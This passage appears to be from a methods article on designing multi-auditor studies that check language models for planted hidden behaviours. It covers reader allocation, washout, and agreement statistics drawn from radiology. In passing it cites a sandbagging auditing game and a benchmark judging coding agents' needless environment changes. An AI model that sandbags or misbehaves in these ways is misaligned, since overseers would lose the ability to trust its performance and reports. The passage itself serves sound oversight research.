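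Radiology studies often deal with this by asking readers where the lesion is. *Dual-energy contrast-enhanced digital mammography* counted a lesion as found only if the reader's mark was in the correct quadrant of the breast and the description fitted the type of lesion. In *A public benchmark for human performance*, readers looking for a brain malformation had to mark a point, draw a box around the suspected area and give a confidence score from 0 to 10.

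An auditor can name the suspected behaviour, the circumstances that trigger it, and the tool outputs or replies that support the conclusion. Researchers can then report separately how often two auditors agree that something is wrong and how often they agree on what it is. The cited evidence also helps explain disagreements, since it shows whether one auditor never saw the decisive output or saw it and dismissed it.

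Researchers can also test a reason by having the auditor make a prediction from it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which Gemma 3, an open Google model, gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. One explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

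If all auditors make yes-or-no predictions about the same 20 experiments, researchers can compare the predictions with one another and with the measured outcomes. Nobody has to decide whether two hypotheses mean the same thing, and the model doesn't need a planted behaviour. But the researchers have to choose the experiments, so the study tests how well auditors understand a known oddity rather than whether they would have found it.

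### Who reads what

The tables below show three ways to allocate four models to four auditors under two tool conditions, chat alone and chat with added tools. "Both" means that the auditor reads the model once under each condition.

In a fully crossed design, every auditor reads every model under both conditions:

| Auditor | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | both | both | both |
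| B | both | both | both | both |
| C | both | both | both | both |
| D | both | both | both | both |

This takes 32 reads. A strict auditor is equally strict under both conditions, and a hard model is equally hard, so neither distorts the comparison between tools. This design is the most efficient for a given number of auditors and models. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family* (Marra, 2024), the FDA recommends it for medical devices for its balance and statistical power. The drawback is that each auditor has a heavy workload and has to read every model twice.

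A split-plot design divides auditors and models into groups:

| Auditor | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | both | | |
| B | both | both | | |
| C | | | both | both |
| D | | | both | both |

Each auditor now does four reads instead of eight. The study can still compare A with B on the same models, but if A and C have different success rates, the difference could come from the auditors or the models. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* notes that this design needs more cases than a fully crossed one, which is a problem when each planted-behaviour model takes work to train.

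A study with only one auditor in each group can't measure agreement, because no two auditors examine the same cases. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists read prostate scans from 480 patients with and without AI help, and each radiologist received a different set of 30 patients. This design measured the effect of AI help with 960 reads instead of the 15,360 that full crossing would have required.

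In a nested design, each auditor works under only one tool condition:

| Auditor | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | chat | chat | chat | chat |
| B | chat | chat | chat | chat |
| C | tools | tools | tools | tools |
| D | tools | tools | tools | tools |

In this design, no auditor reads a model twice, and nothing learned with the tools can influence a read without them. *PatchLens* (2026), a study of two interactive programs for teaching people how language models work, randomly assigned each participant one program for this reason. The design also suits tools that require long training. Its weakness is that C and D may be better auditors than A and B regardless of the tools.

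A nested study needs more readers to make up for that. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* calculates sample sizes using results from an earlier imaging study. A fully crossed study would need 8 readers and 134 cases (2,144 reads) for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between two imaging methods. A nested study would need 20 readers, 10 for each method, and 135 cases (2,700 reads).

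#### Two designs in one study

Gennaro, Baldan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI*, used both approaches on 461 women at increased risk of breast cancer. Contrast-enhanced mammography produces an image much like an ordinary mammogram and a second one that highlights abnormal blood flow. In a fully crossed comparison, which they call factorial, four radiologists read the ordinary-looking images alone and then with the enhanced ones. The area under the ROC curve rose for all four, from an average of 0.856 to 0.936. Since the same radiologists read the same women's images both times, differences between radiologists can't explain the rise.

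The researchers used a nested design to compare the enhanced mammograms with MRI, so four other radiologists read the MRI scans. The average areas were almost identical, at 0.936 and 0.933, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.034 to 0.041. But the mammography group had two to five years of experience with their method, while the MRI group had eight to fifteen with theirs. If experience helped the MRI group, equally experienced readers might have done better with enhanced mammograms than with MRI. The researchers had a good reason to nest, because they wanted readers who already knew each method, but the result reflects differences between the readers as well as between the methods.

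Studies often end up with an irregular pattern of who read what, because someone drops out or a site can only read some of the cases. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (Wen and Gallas, 2023) extends the analysis of quantitative scores to such patterns. The method covers differences between two readers or within one reader, whether the scores come from one imaging method or two. A missing read therefore doesn't ruin a study, as long as enough auditors still overlap on enough models.

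### Order, blinding and training

Auditors improve with practice and get tired, so each should audit the models in a different random order. The order of the tool conditions should also be balanced, because if everyone starts with chat alone, any improvement from practice will look like a benefit of the tools. With only a few auditors, randomization can leave the order unbalanced, so it is safer to have half of them start with each condition, or to mix the conditions evenly through each auditor's list.

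*Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases* is a good model for the procedure. Eighteen readers looked for cancer that had spread to bone, with and without an extra image that highlighted changes since the last scan. Nine readers, chosen at random, started without the extra image, and the other nine started with it. Each reader saw the patients in a different random order, waited more than 30 days between the two sessions, and practised beforehand on ten other patients.

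Practice is especially important for interpretability tools, because most auditors will know them less well than ordinary chat. Without practice, a study may measure how quickly people learn a tool rather than how useful it is. In *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks*, observers trained on the first 24 images of each set of 96, seeing the correct answer after each one, and were tested on the other 72. An audit study can do the same with a few training models, as long as their planted behaviours don't appear in the test.

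During the test, auditors should not know which models have a planted behaviour, how many do, or what other auditors concluded. Researchers must withhold feedback until every auditor has finished. File names and model names can reveal the answer, so researchers should replace them with neutral codes.

### Washout and spoiling

When the same person reads a case twice, the first read can influence the second. Radiologists deal with this by leaving a gap, called a washout interval, to give the reader time to forget. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, found 68 experiments in two radiology journals where memory could have affected the results. The median gap was 14 days. In 15 of the experiments, at least one condition came at the same point in the sequence for all readers, so memory could favour whichever condition came later.

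Medical images seem to be forgotten quickly. Haygood and colleagues cite research in which no conscious memory of the images remained after 50 days. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) tested 33 radiologists on new X-rays of patients they had already seen, after gaps of at least a day and usually less than a week. The radiologists recognized 50% of these patients and wrongly claimed to remember 20% of the patients they had not seen before.

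A washout interval won't help with a planted behaviour, because the behaviour is too easy to remember. Once auditors know it, they can't usefully audit the same case again, even if nobody told them the answer. An auditor who finds the behaviour with chat alone will already know it when the tools become available.

The sandbagging game described by Taylor and colleagues shows how hard this is to repair afterwards. The auditing team had not used sparse autoencoders because training them for every model would have taken too long. After the game, the researchers tried published autoencoders on two models they already knew were sandbagging. They found features that a blind team might have taken as evidence, but remained largely divided over how much the tool would have helped.

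Auditing one model can also spoil a person's reads of others. AuditBench has 56 models and 14 behaviours, so a person who has identified a behaviour in one model will recognize it more easily in the other three that share it. Each person can therefore do at most 14 unspoiled reads, and someone who has studied the published list of behaviours can do none.

Repeated reads by the same person can still work for small cases. An auditor who rates 200 individual features will probably forget most of them within weeks, so a second round can measure within-auditor variation. For whole models, researchers need new people or AI auditors.

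### Six auditors and forty models

A fully crossed study with 6 auditors, 40 models and 2 tool conditions needs 6 × 40 × 2 = 480 reads. At two hours each, that is 960 hours in total, or four full-time weeks per auditor. If the auditors are people, their memory of the first read of each model is also likely to spoil the second.

If each auditor instead reads each model once, with the added tools for half the models and chat alone for the other half, the study needs 240 reads. That takes 480 hours in total, or two weeks per auditor. Each model should get three reads under each condition. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six auditors get the tools, so with 20 planted-behaviour models and 20 clean ones, the researchers can use every combination once in each set.

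The table gives the allocation for the first ten planted-behaviour models, where + means a read with the added tools and – means chat alone:

| Auditor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| B | + | + | + | + | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| C | + | – | – | – | + | + | + | – | – | – |
| D | – | + | – | – | + | – | – | + | + | – |
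| E | – | – | + | – | – | + | – | + | – | + |
| F | – | – | – | + | – | – | + | – | + | + |

For models 11 to 20, every + becomes – and vice versa. The clean models, 21 to 40, follow the same pattern as 1 to 20, so each auditor uses the tools on 10 planted-behaviour models and 10 clean ones. The researchers assign the numbers to models at random and shuffle the order for each auditor, so that auditor A doesn't do ten tool reads in a row. The 20 planted behaviours should all be different.

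In the allocation above, any two auditors read 16 models under the same condition, 8 with the tools and 8 without. A simpler design would give A, B and C the tools for the first half of the models and D, E and F the tools for the second half. This would still give a fair estimate of the tools' average effect, but A and D would never read the same model under the same condition, so any disagreement between them could come from the tools.

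Compared with full crossing, the 240-read study loses the following:

- **Changes of mind.** No auditor reads the same model under both conditions, so the study can't show that the tools led a particular auditor to a different verdict on a particular model. It can only compare averages.
- **Most comparisons between auditors.** With six reads of a model under one condition, there are 15 pairs of verdicts to compare. With three reads there are only 3. Over the whole study, the number of pairs under the same condition falls from 1,200 to 240, so halving the reads removes four fifths of the evidence on agreement.
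- **Precision about individuals.** An auditor's sensitivity with the tools rests on 10 models instead of 20, and the comparison with chat alone uses 10 different models, which may be harder or easier.

Neither design measures within-auditor variation, since no auditor reads the same model twice under the same condition. If the researchers mainly want to measure agreement, they could drop one tool condition and have all six auditors read all 40 models under the other. That also takes 240 reads, but it gives 600 pairs of verdicts instead of 240.

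Researchers can still record when auditors change their minds by dividing each read into two stages, as Gennaro and colleagues did with the mammograms. The auditor records a verdict after using chat alone, then gets the tools and records another. The second verdict is meant to build on the first stage, so remembering that stage doesn't spoil the comparison. But because the tools always come second, some of the improvement may come from the extra time. To check this, the researchers can replace the tools with another hour of chat in a random half of the reads and compare how much the verdicts improve in each half.

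## Computing agreement between auditors

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two auditors give the same verdict. It gives credit for luck, since two auditors who decided by tossing a coin would still agree on about half the models. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, discounts this:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is what the two auditors would reach if each flagged the same number of models but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

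### Two studies with 90% agreement

Suppose auditors A and B each read 100 models and answer yes or no. In a balanced study they flag half the models, and in a mostly clean one they flag very few:

| | Balanced study | Mostly clean study |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 45 | 2 |
| Both clear | 45 | 88 |
| Only A flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only B flags | 5 | 5 |
| **Percent agreement** | 90% | 90% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.80 | 0.23 |
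| **Prevalence-adjusted kappa** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| **Positive agreement** | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| **Negative agreement** | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In the balanced study, each auditor flags 50 models. If they picked at random, they would both flag 25% of the models and both clear another 25%, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80, which means the auditors' agreement is 80% of the way from chance to perfect.

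In the mostly clean study, each auditor flags only 7 models. If they picked at random, they would agree on 0.07² + 0.93² = 87% of the models, nearly always because both cleared them. The auditors actually agree on 90%, which is 3 percentage points above chance. Perfect agreement would be 13 points above chance, so kappa is 3/13, or 0.23.

Prevalence-adjusted kappa (in full, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) sets *p*ₑ to 0.5 regardless of the auditors' ratings, so it equals 2*p*ₒ − 1. As *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) points out, it depends only on the observed agreement. It therefore rescales percent agreement without adding information.

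Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different *p*ₑ. For yes-or-no verdicts it is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of models that the auditors flag. In the mostly clean study this is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.13, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.89. When two auditors flag equally often, the chance agreement in AC1 equals the chance disagreement in kappa, so kappa falls and AC1 rises as verdicts become more lopsided.

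Positive agreement is calculated from the flags alone. It is twice the number of models that both auditors flagged, divided by the total number of flags they raised. In the mostly clean study, this is 4/14 = 0.29. Because A and B raised seven flags each, this is also the chance that B flagged a model that A had flagged. If a developer asked B for a second opinion on the seven models A flagged, B would clear five of them, which no one would expect from the 90% agreement or the AC1 of 0.89. Negative agreement is the same calculation for clearances.

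### The dispute over chance

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to two paradoxes of kappa. The first is that kappa can be low when agreement is high. The second is that kappa can be higher when auditors flag at different rates than when they flag at similar rates. Suppose that in the mostly clean study, A had raised all ten of the disputed flags, so that A flagged 12 models and B only 2. The auditors would still agree on 90% of the models, but kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.26. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows that the second paradox holds generally when observed agreement is the same. Anyone who reports kappa should therefore also report how often each auditor flags.

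In the extreme case, one auditor gives every model the same verdict. Kappa is then zero however often the other auditor agrees, unless they agree on every model, in which case *p*ₑ is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored AI models for analysing satellite and map data. On one attribute, a rater gave every model the same score, and kappa was 0.00 even though the raters agreed on 13 of 14 models. The study also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which they agreed on all 14, but if every score was identical, that figure can only be a placeholder. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares two language models' labels for research papers, handles this case better by calling kappa undefined.

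Gwet (2008) argues that kappa miscalculates chance agreement. Its *p*ₑ treats every verdict as a possible random pick, so two careful auditors who clear 88 clean models get almost no credit for agreeing. Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that only some verdicts are guesses, and its *p*ₑ can never exceed 0.5. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends AC1 in all cases. In that study, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. Observed agreement on whether each trial had randomized individuals or whole communities was 84%, while kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88.

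Their data also count against that advice, because a shared habit of giving the usual answer is enough to produce a high AC1. One evaluator classified all 57 trials as individual, so the three never agreed that a trial was a community trial, and their AC1 of 0.88 is no evidence that they could recognize one. On the type of trial design, Zec and colleagues suspect that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the rarer designs from the common one, yet AC1 was still 0.78.

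The same could easily happen in an audit. Two auditors who never look at the models and each flag 5% of them at random will agree on about 90.5% of the models. Kappa will be about zero, which is correct because their verdicts are unrelated, but AC1 will be about 0.90.

AC1 also changes when a verdict option is added that nobody chooses, because its *p*ₑ divides by the number of categories minus one. In the balanced study, an unused "unsure" option would raise AC1 from 0.80 to 0.87 and leave kappa unchanged. The researcher has to decide whether to count unused categories, and should report that decision.

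*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) concludes that the two statistics are too different for one to replace the other. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) adds that nobody observes chance agreement (*p*ₑ), which always follows from an assumption about how auditors would behave if they had nothing to agree on. It also cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. That stability is an advantage in a small study, but it doesn't help much if AC1 is meant to replace kappa, because the two measure different things.

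For audits, the critics of AC1 have the better argument. Hidden behaviours are probably rare in ordinary models, and an audit exists to find them, so a study should not reward auditors for agreeing that clean models are clean. Kappa shows whether the verdicts are related, but it is hard to interpret alone. A kappa of 0.23 could mean that the auditors disagreed about most suspect models or that there were hardly any suspect models. The four counts behind these statistics, together with positive and negative agreement, distinguish the two cases.

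### The same auditors on a different mix of models

Kappa can change even when the auditors' sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose two auditors each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, and their errors are independent given the model's true state. On an affected model, both flag it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time. On a clean model, both clear it with probability 0.81 and both flag it with probability 0.01. Their percent agreement is therefore 82% on any mix of affected and clean models.

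If half the models are affected, each auditor flags half of them. Chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. If 5% are affected, each auditor flags 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of the models. Chance agreement is then 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.76, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.25. The table extends the calculation:

| Share of models affected | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
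|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

For two auditors with the same sensitivity and specificity, there is a general formula. Write *π* for the share of affected models and *q* for the share that each auditor flags. Then

kappa = *π*(1 − *π*)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [*q*(1 − *q*)].

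The factor *π*(1 − *π*) is largest when half the models are affected and shrinks towards zero as the share of affected models approaches 0% or 100%. On a benchmark like AuditBench, where every model has a planted behaviour, two auditors who each found it 90% of the time with independent errors would have a kappa of zero. Any kappa above zero on such a benchmark comes from auditors succeeding and failing on the same models, usually because some models are harder than others.

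A study with 20 planted-behaviour models and 20 clean ones will thus produce a much higher kappa than the same auditors would reach on models awaiting release. An even mix is the efficient way to learn about both kinds of model, but neither the kappa nor the AC1 it produces carries over to pre-release audits. In the table, AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76 while positive agreement falls by more than half.

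Researchers can carry over the two tables behind the kappa, one for planted-behaviour models and one for clean models. They can weight these by any assumed share of affected models and recompute every statistic. With the auditors above and a share of 5%, both would flag 0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5% of models, and exactly one would flag 18%. A developer would then have to resolve more than three disputed models for every model that both auditors flagged. This calculation uses the observed tables, so it works even if the auditors' errors are related. It assumes that real hidden behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones. Nobody knows the true share, so it makes sense to try several.

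### Judges that almost never saw a violation

The effect is not confined to invented numbers. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, tested whether language models could judge the conduct of AI coding agents. Three people independently labelled 200 agent runs, and the majority label counted as the human verdict. Three language models then judged the same runs. Among other things, they looked for needless changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages, for excessive use of resources, such as repeating a failing command, and for failures to read the right files. Each cell gives percent agreement with the human verdict, then kappa:

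| Judge | Environment changes | Excessive resource use | Reading the wrong files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 | 96.5%, 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 85.0%, 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 | 85.0%, −0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappas largely to prevalence. In most of the tasks, agents rarely changed the environment or wasted resources, so chance agreement was close to 1 and a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa down to about zero. This explanation is correct, but there is a more serious problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the human verdict on environment changes in only 4 of the 200 runs. Kappa is negative only if the number of shared flags times the number of shared clearances is less than the number of runs flagged only by the model times the number flagged only by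 the human. With four disagreements, the product of the last two numbers is at most 2 × 2 = 4, while a single shared flag would make the product of the first two 1 × 195 = 195. A negative kappa here would therefore mean that the model and the human never flagged the same run.

Claude and the human majority never flagged the same run for environment changes, so positive agreement was zero. The same reasoning applies to Claude on resource use and to Gemini on both. The human majority found at most three runs with needless environment changes, too few to test whether a judge recognizes them. The 98% shows that Claude rarely raised false alarms, but not that it could find a violation. Switching from kappa to AC1 would have hidden this problem, because AC1 would have been close to 1.

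Kappa can also fail to distinguish a judge that flags almost nothing from one that flags about half of all runs. Both can have a kappa of zero, and only the counts show the difference. DeepSeek V3.2 disagreed with people about resource use in 104 of the 200 runs, presumably because it raised many false alarms, but its kappa of 0.01 is almost the same as Claude's.

### Matching the statistic to the verdict

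Cohen's kappa covers two auditors who sort cases into categories. Other verdicts and larger groups need other statistics. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, survey the options for radiology, and most of their advice applies directly:

| Verdict | Auditors and reads | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | Two auditors | Cohen's kappa |
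| Yes or no, or unordered categories | Three or more, with equal numbers of reads per model | Fleiss's kappa |
| Any of these forms | Any number, with some reads missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered ratings | Two auditors | Weighted kappa |
| Probabilities | Two or more auditors | Intraclass correlation and limits of agreement |

#### Several auditors and missing reads

Fleiss's kappa replaces percent agreement with the share of pairs of auditors who agree. Six auditors reading the same model form 15 pairs. If four of them flag the model, six pairs agree that something is wrong and one pair agrees that nothing is, so agreement is 7/15, or 47%. The average over all models is *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ is the chance that two random draws from everyone's pooled verdicts would match. Neither depends on which auditors read which model, so Fleiss's kappa suits a design in which each model gets three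 reads from a changing group of auditors. But every model must have the same number of reads, which is no longer the case if one auditor drops out.

Krippendorff's alpha can be computed even when some reads are missing, because it uses every model with at least two verdicts. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same model and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between verdicts drawn at random from the whole study. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, using either same or different for categories or the squared difference for numbers. For yes-or-no verdicts, alpha is nearly identical to kappa, so it is just as sensitive to prevalence. It is 0.80 in the balanced study above and 0.24 in the mostly clean one.

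Software can differ in how it computes agreement. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source package for analysing long transcripts of AI agents. The package reports both alpha and AC1 when several language-model judges label the same material. Its pairwise agreement counts every pair of labels equally, so cases with more labels have more influence. Its AC1 counts only the categories that at least one judge used. If all judges chose the same category throughout, the package reports both coefficients as unavailable, which is safer than printing 0 or 1. It also reports each judge's coverage, because agreement can look better than it is when judges fail to answer on the hard cases.

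The same statistics work for free-text hypotheses once someone has sorted them into categories, but an auditor may name several behaviours for one model. *Measuring agreement among several raters* generalizes Fleiss's kappa to raters who may choose more than one category, including nested categories. It advises checking each category's kappa separately, because an overall figure can hide a category with high agreement but low kappa, which in an audit might be the rarest and most dangerous behaviour.

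#### Ordered ratings

If auditors rate their suspicion from 1 to 5, weighted kappa assigns a penalty to each disagreement. With linear weights the penalty is the number of steps between the ratings, and with quadratic weights it is the square of that number. The penalty for ratings of 1 and 5 is therefore 4 times the penalty for ratings of 4 and 5 with linear weights, and 16 times with quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total observed penalty to the total penalty expected by chance.

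The choice of weights can change how strong the agreement looks. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters disagreed most about how easily people could access and deploy each model. All of these disagreements were between levels 2 and 3, and quadratic-weighted kappa was still 0.912. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators counted citations in legal rulings, and kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights. The lower quadratic figure suggests that the few disagreements included some large ones.

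A one-step difference between two auditors' scores can change the decision about a model. If a developer holds back any model with a score of 4 or more, scores of 3 and 4 lead to opposite decisions, but weighted kappa counts them as a small disagreement. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the data, and also report unweighted kappa for the decision itself.

#### Probabilities

For probabilities, correlation is a tempting choice but a bad one. If A's probability is always 0.3 higher than B's, the correlation between them is a perfect 1, although they never agree. The intraclass correlation avoids this. It divides the variation in scores into variation between models (*V*ₘ), variation between auditors who are generally higher or lower than others (*V*ₐ), and everything else (*V*ₑ), and gives the share that comes from the models:

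intraclass correlation = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₐ + *V*ₑ).

Suppose these variances are 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is then 0.06/0.10 = 0.60. A version for consistency leaves out *V*ₐ, because an auditor who generally gives higher scores may still rank the models correctly, and gives 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. Another version describes the average of several auditors instead of one. With six auditors, the variation that doesn't come from the models shrinks to a sixth, and the result is 0.90. All three figures describe the same data, so an intraclass correlation of 0.90 means very little unless the version is known. Geijer and colleagues say that researchers must report which version they used, including whether the same auditors read every model and whether the auditors are a sample from a wider population or the only ones of interest. They also cite a suggested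 minimum of 30 varied cases and three raters.

The intraclass correlation, like kappa, depends on the mix of models. If the study had used only ordinary models, which differ less from one another, *V*ₘ might be 0.01 instead of 0.06. The same auditors with the same habits would then have an intraclass correlation of 0.20.

Limits of agreement avoid this problem because they are in the same units as the verdict. They are the mean difference between two auditors' scores plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and about 95% of differences should fall between them. *Three-way Mixed Effect ANOVA to Estimate MRMC Limits of Agreement* (Wen and Gallas, 2021) extends the method to studies with many readers and cases. For two auditors drawn at random and using the same tools, the differences have a mean of zero and a variance of twice the sum of *V*ₐ and *V*ₑ. In the example, the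 variance is 0.08, so the standard deviation is 0.28 and the limits are −0.55 and +0.55.

Even with an intraclass correlation of 0.60, these limits mean that one auditor could easily give a model a 20% chance of having a hidden behaviour while another gives it 70%. Auditing more models would make the estimates of the limits more precise but wouldn't bring the limits closer together, because they describe how far individual verdicts differ. The limits also count the step from 1% to 5% as smaller than the step from 50% to 60%. If small probabilities matter, researchers can compute the limits on log odds instead.

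### Confidence intervals

Another set of models would have given a different kappa. The usual way to estimate how different is the bootstrap, which treats the models in the study as a stand-in for all the models it could have included. For a study of 20 models, it works as follows:

1. Draw 20 models at random from the 20, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the auditors' verdicts on a model together.
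2. Compute kappa for this new set.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

*Whose Safety?* uses this method and draws separately within each stratum of its sample. An audit study can also draw models with planted behaviours separately from clean ones, to keep their proportions fixed. If several models share a behaviour, the researchers should draw them as a group, since auditors who miss the behaviour in one model will probably miss it in the others. AuditBench's 56 models would then count as 14 groups.

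With 20 models, the intervals for kappa are very wide. If two auditors both flag 9, both clear 9 and disagree on the other two, kappa is 0.80 and the interval runs from about 0.5 to 1. If they both flag 1, both clear 17 and disagree on the other two, agreement is again 90%, but kappa is 0.44 and the interval runs from about −0.1 to 1. In the second case, the auditors agree on a flag for only one model, and over a third of the resampled sets leave that model out. About 4% of the sets contain only models that both auditors cleared, so kappa is undefined for them.

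Even 100 models may be too few when flags are rare. The standard large-sample formula gives a confidence interval for kappa of 0.68 to 0.92 in the balanced study and −0.09 to 0.56 in the mostly clean one. Halving the width takes about four times as many models. For comparison, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, needed 59 cases for a 90% chance of showing that kappa differed from 0.50.

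The bootstrap fails when agreement is perfect. If two auditors agree on all 20 models, every resampled set also has perfect agreement, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. An exact calculation for percent agreement shows that the true rate could be as low as 83%. Researchers with perfect or nearly perfect agreement should report the exact interval instead.

Several statistics programs, including SPSS, print a standard error for Fleiss's kappa that assumes the auditors agree only by chance. That is suitable for testing whether there is any agreement beyond chance, but Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that it is invalid for confidence intervals. Geijer and colleagues recommend the bootstrap here too. As with the two researchers who rated 40 features, none of these intervals accounts for the choice of auditors.

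### What counts as good agreement

In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed labels for kappa that researchers still use: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They did not base the boundaries on data. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the benchmarks were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline.

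The labels can mislead because kappa depends on the proportion of affected models as well as on the auditors. The two auditors with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 have substantial agreement when half the models are affected, fair agreement when 5% are, and slight agreement when 1% are. With 20 models, the interval from 0.5 to 1 includes moderate, substantial and almost perfect agreement. Applying the labels to AC1 is even more misleading, because two auditors who flag 5% of models at random would have almost perfect agreement. Vach and Gerke advise against it, as do Geijer and colleagues.

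Other conventions use different cut-offs. Zec and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as high agreement, whereas Transect shows a red warning when alpha for a group of AI judges is below 0.66 and an amber one up to 0.80. A coefficient of 0.62 between two auditors would therefore count as high agreement under the first convention but fall in the red range under the second. Transect's cut-offs are explicitly meant to help a person decide where to look. Pilditch and colleagues add that the absence of a warning doesn't show that the labels are reliable.

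A better standard is one based on the decision that the audit informs. A developer that plans to rely on one auditor per model could decide before the study that when one auditor flags a model, a second should also flag it at least 80% of the time. Positive agreement measures this rate directly, and its confidence interval shows whether the study had enough flagged models to determine if the rate meets the 80% threshold.

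## Separating differences between auditors from differences between models

Agreement statistics show how much auditors differ, but most studies also test whether a tool makes auditors more accurate. Any measured gain is uncertain because other auditors might have gained more or less from the tool, and the same auditors might have gained more or less on other models. A claim about auditors and models in general needs a confidence interval that accounts for both sources of variation.

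*Docs are ROCs* (2020), a paper on estimating average human performance in diagnostic studies, reports that researchers who pool readers' sensitivity and specificity almost always calculate confidence intervals from the number of cases and ignore the number of readers. With fewer than ten readers, these intervals leave out a large part of the uncertainty.

### Five auditors and 4,480 runs

Suppose that five AI auditors each audit 56 planted-behaviour models, 16 times per model with chat alone and 16 times with an added tool. The numbers of models and runs are the same as in AuditBench, which had only one auditor. Each tool condition then has 5 × 56 × 16 = 4,480 runs, and the success rates are:

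| Auditor | Chat alone | With the tool | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 58% | 18 |
| B | 46% | 50% | 4 |
| C | 50% | 44% | −6 |
| D | 34% | 46% | 12 |
| E | 40% | 42% | 2 |
| **Average** | 42% | 48% | 6 |

The simplest analysis treats all the runs as independent. About 45% of them succeed, so the standard error of the gain is √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 4,480), or 1.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 8 points, which looks like solid evidence that the tool helps.

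The runs are not independent, because each auditor contributes 896 of them per condition. Auditor C did worse with the tool, and another thousand runs by C would not show how a sixth auditor would do. The interval from 4 to 8 describes only what would probably happen if the same five auditors audited the same 56 models again.

An analysis that treats the auditor as the unit has five observations, one gain per auditor. The gains have a standard deviation of 9.3 points, so the standard error of their average is 9.3/√5 = 4.1. With only five observations, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from −5.5 to 17.5 points. The tool might help the average auditor a great deal or make them worse.

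This second analysis, a paired *t* test, still doesn't account for the choice of models. All five auditors read the same 56 models, so if those models happen to suit the tool, all five gains will be too high, and the spread between them won't show it.

### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

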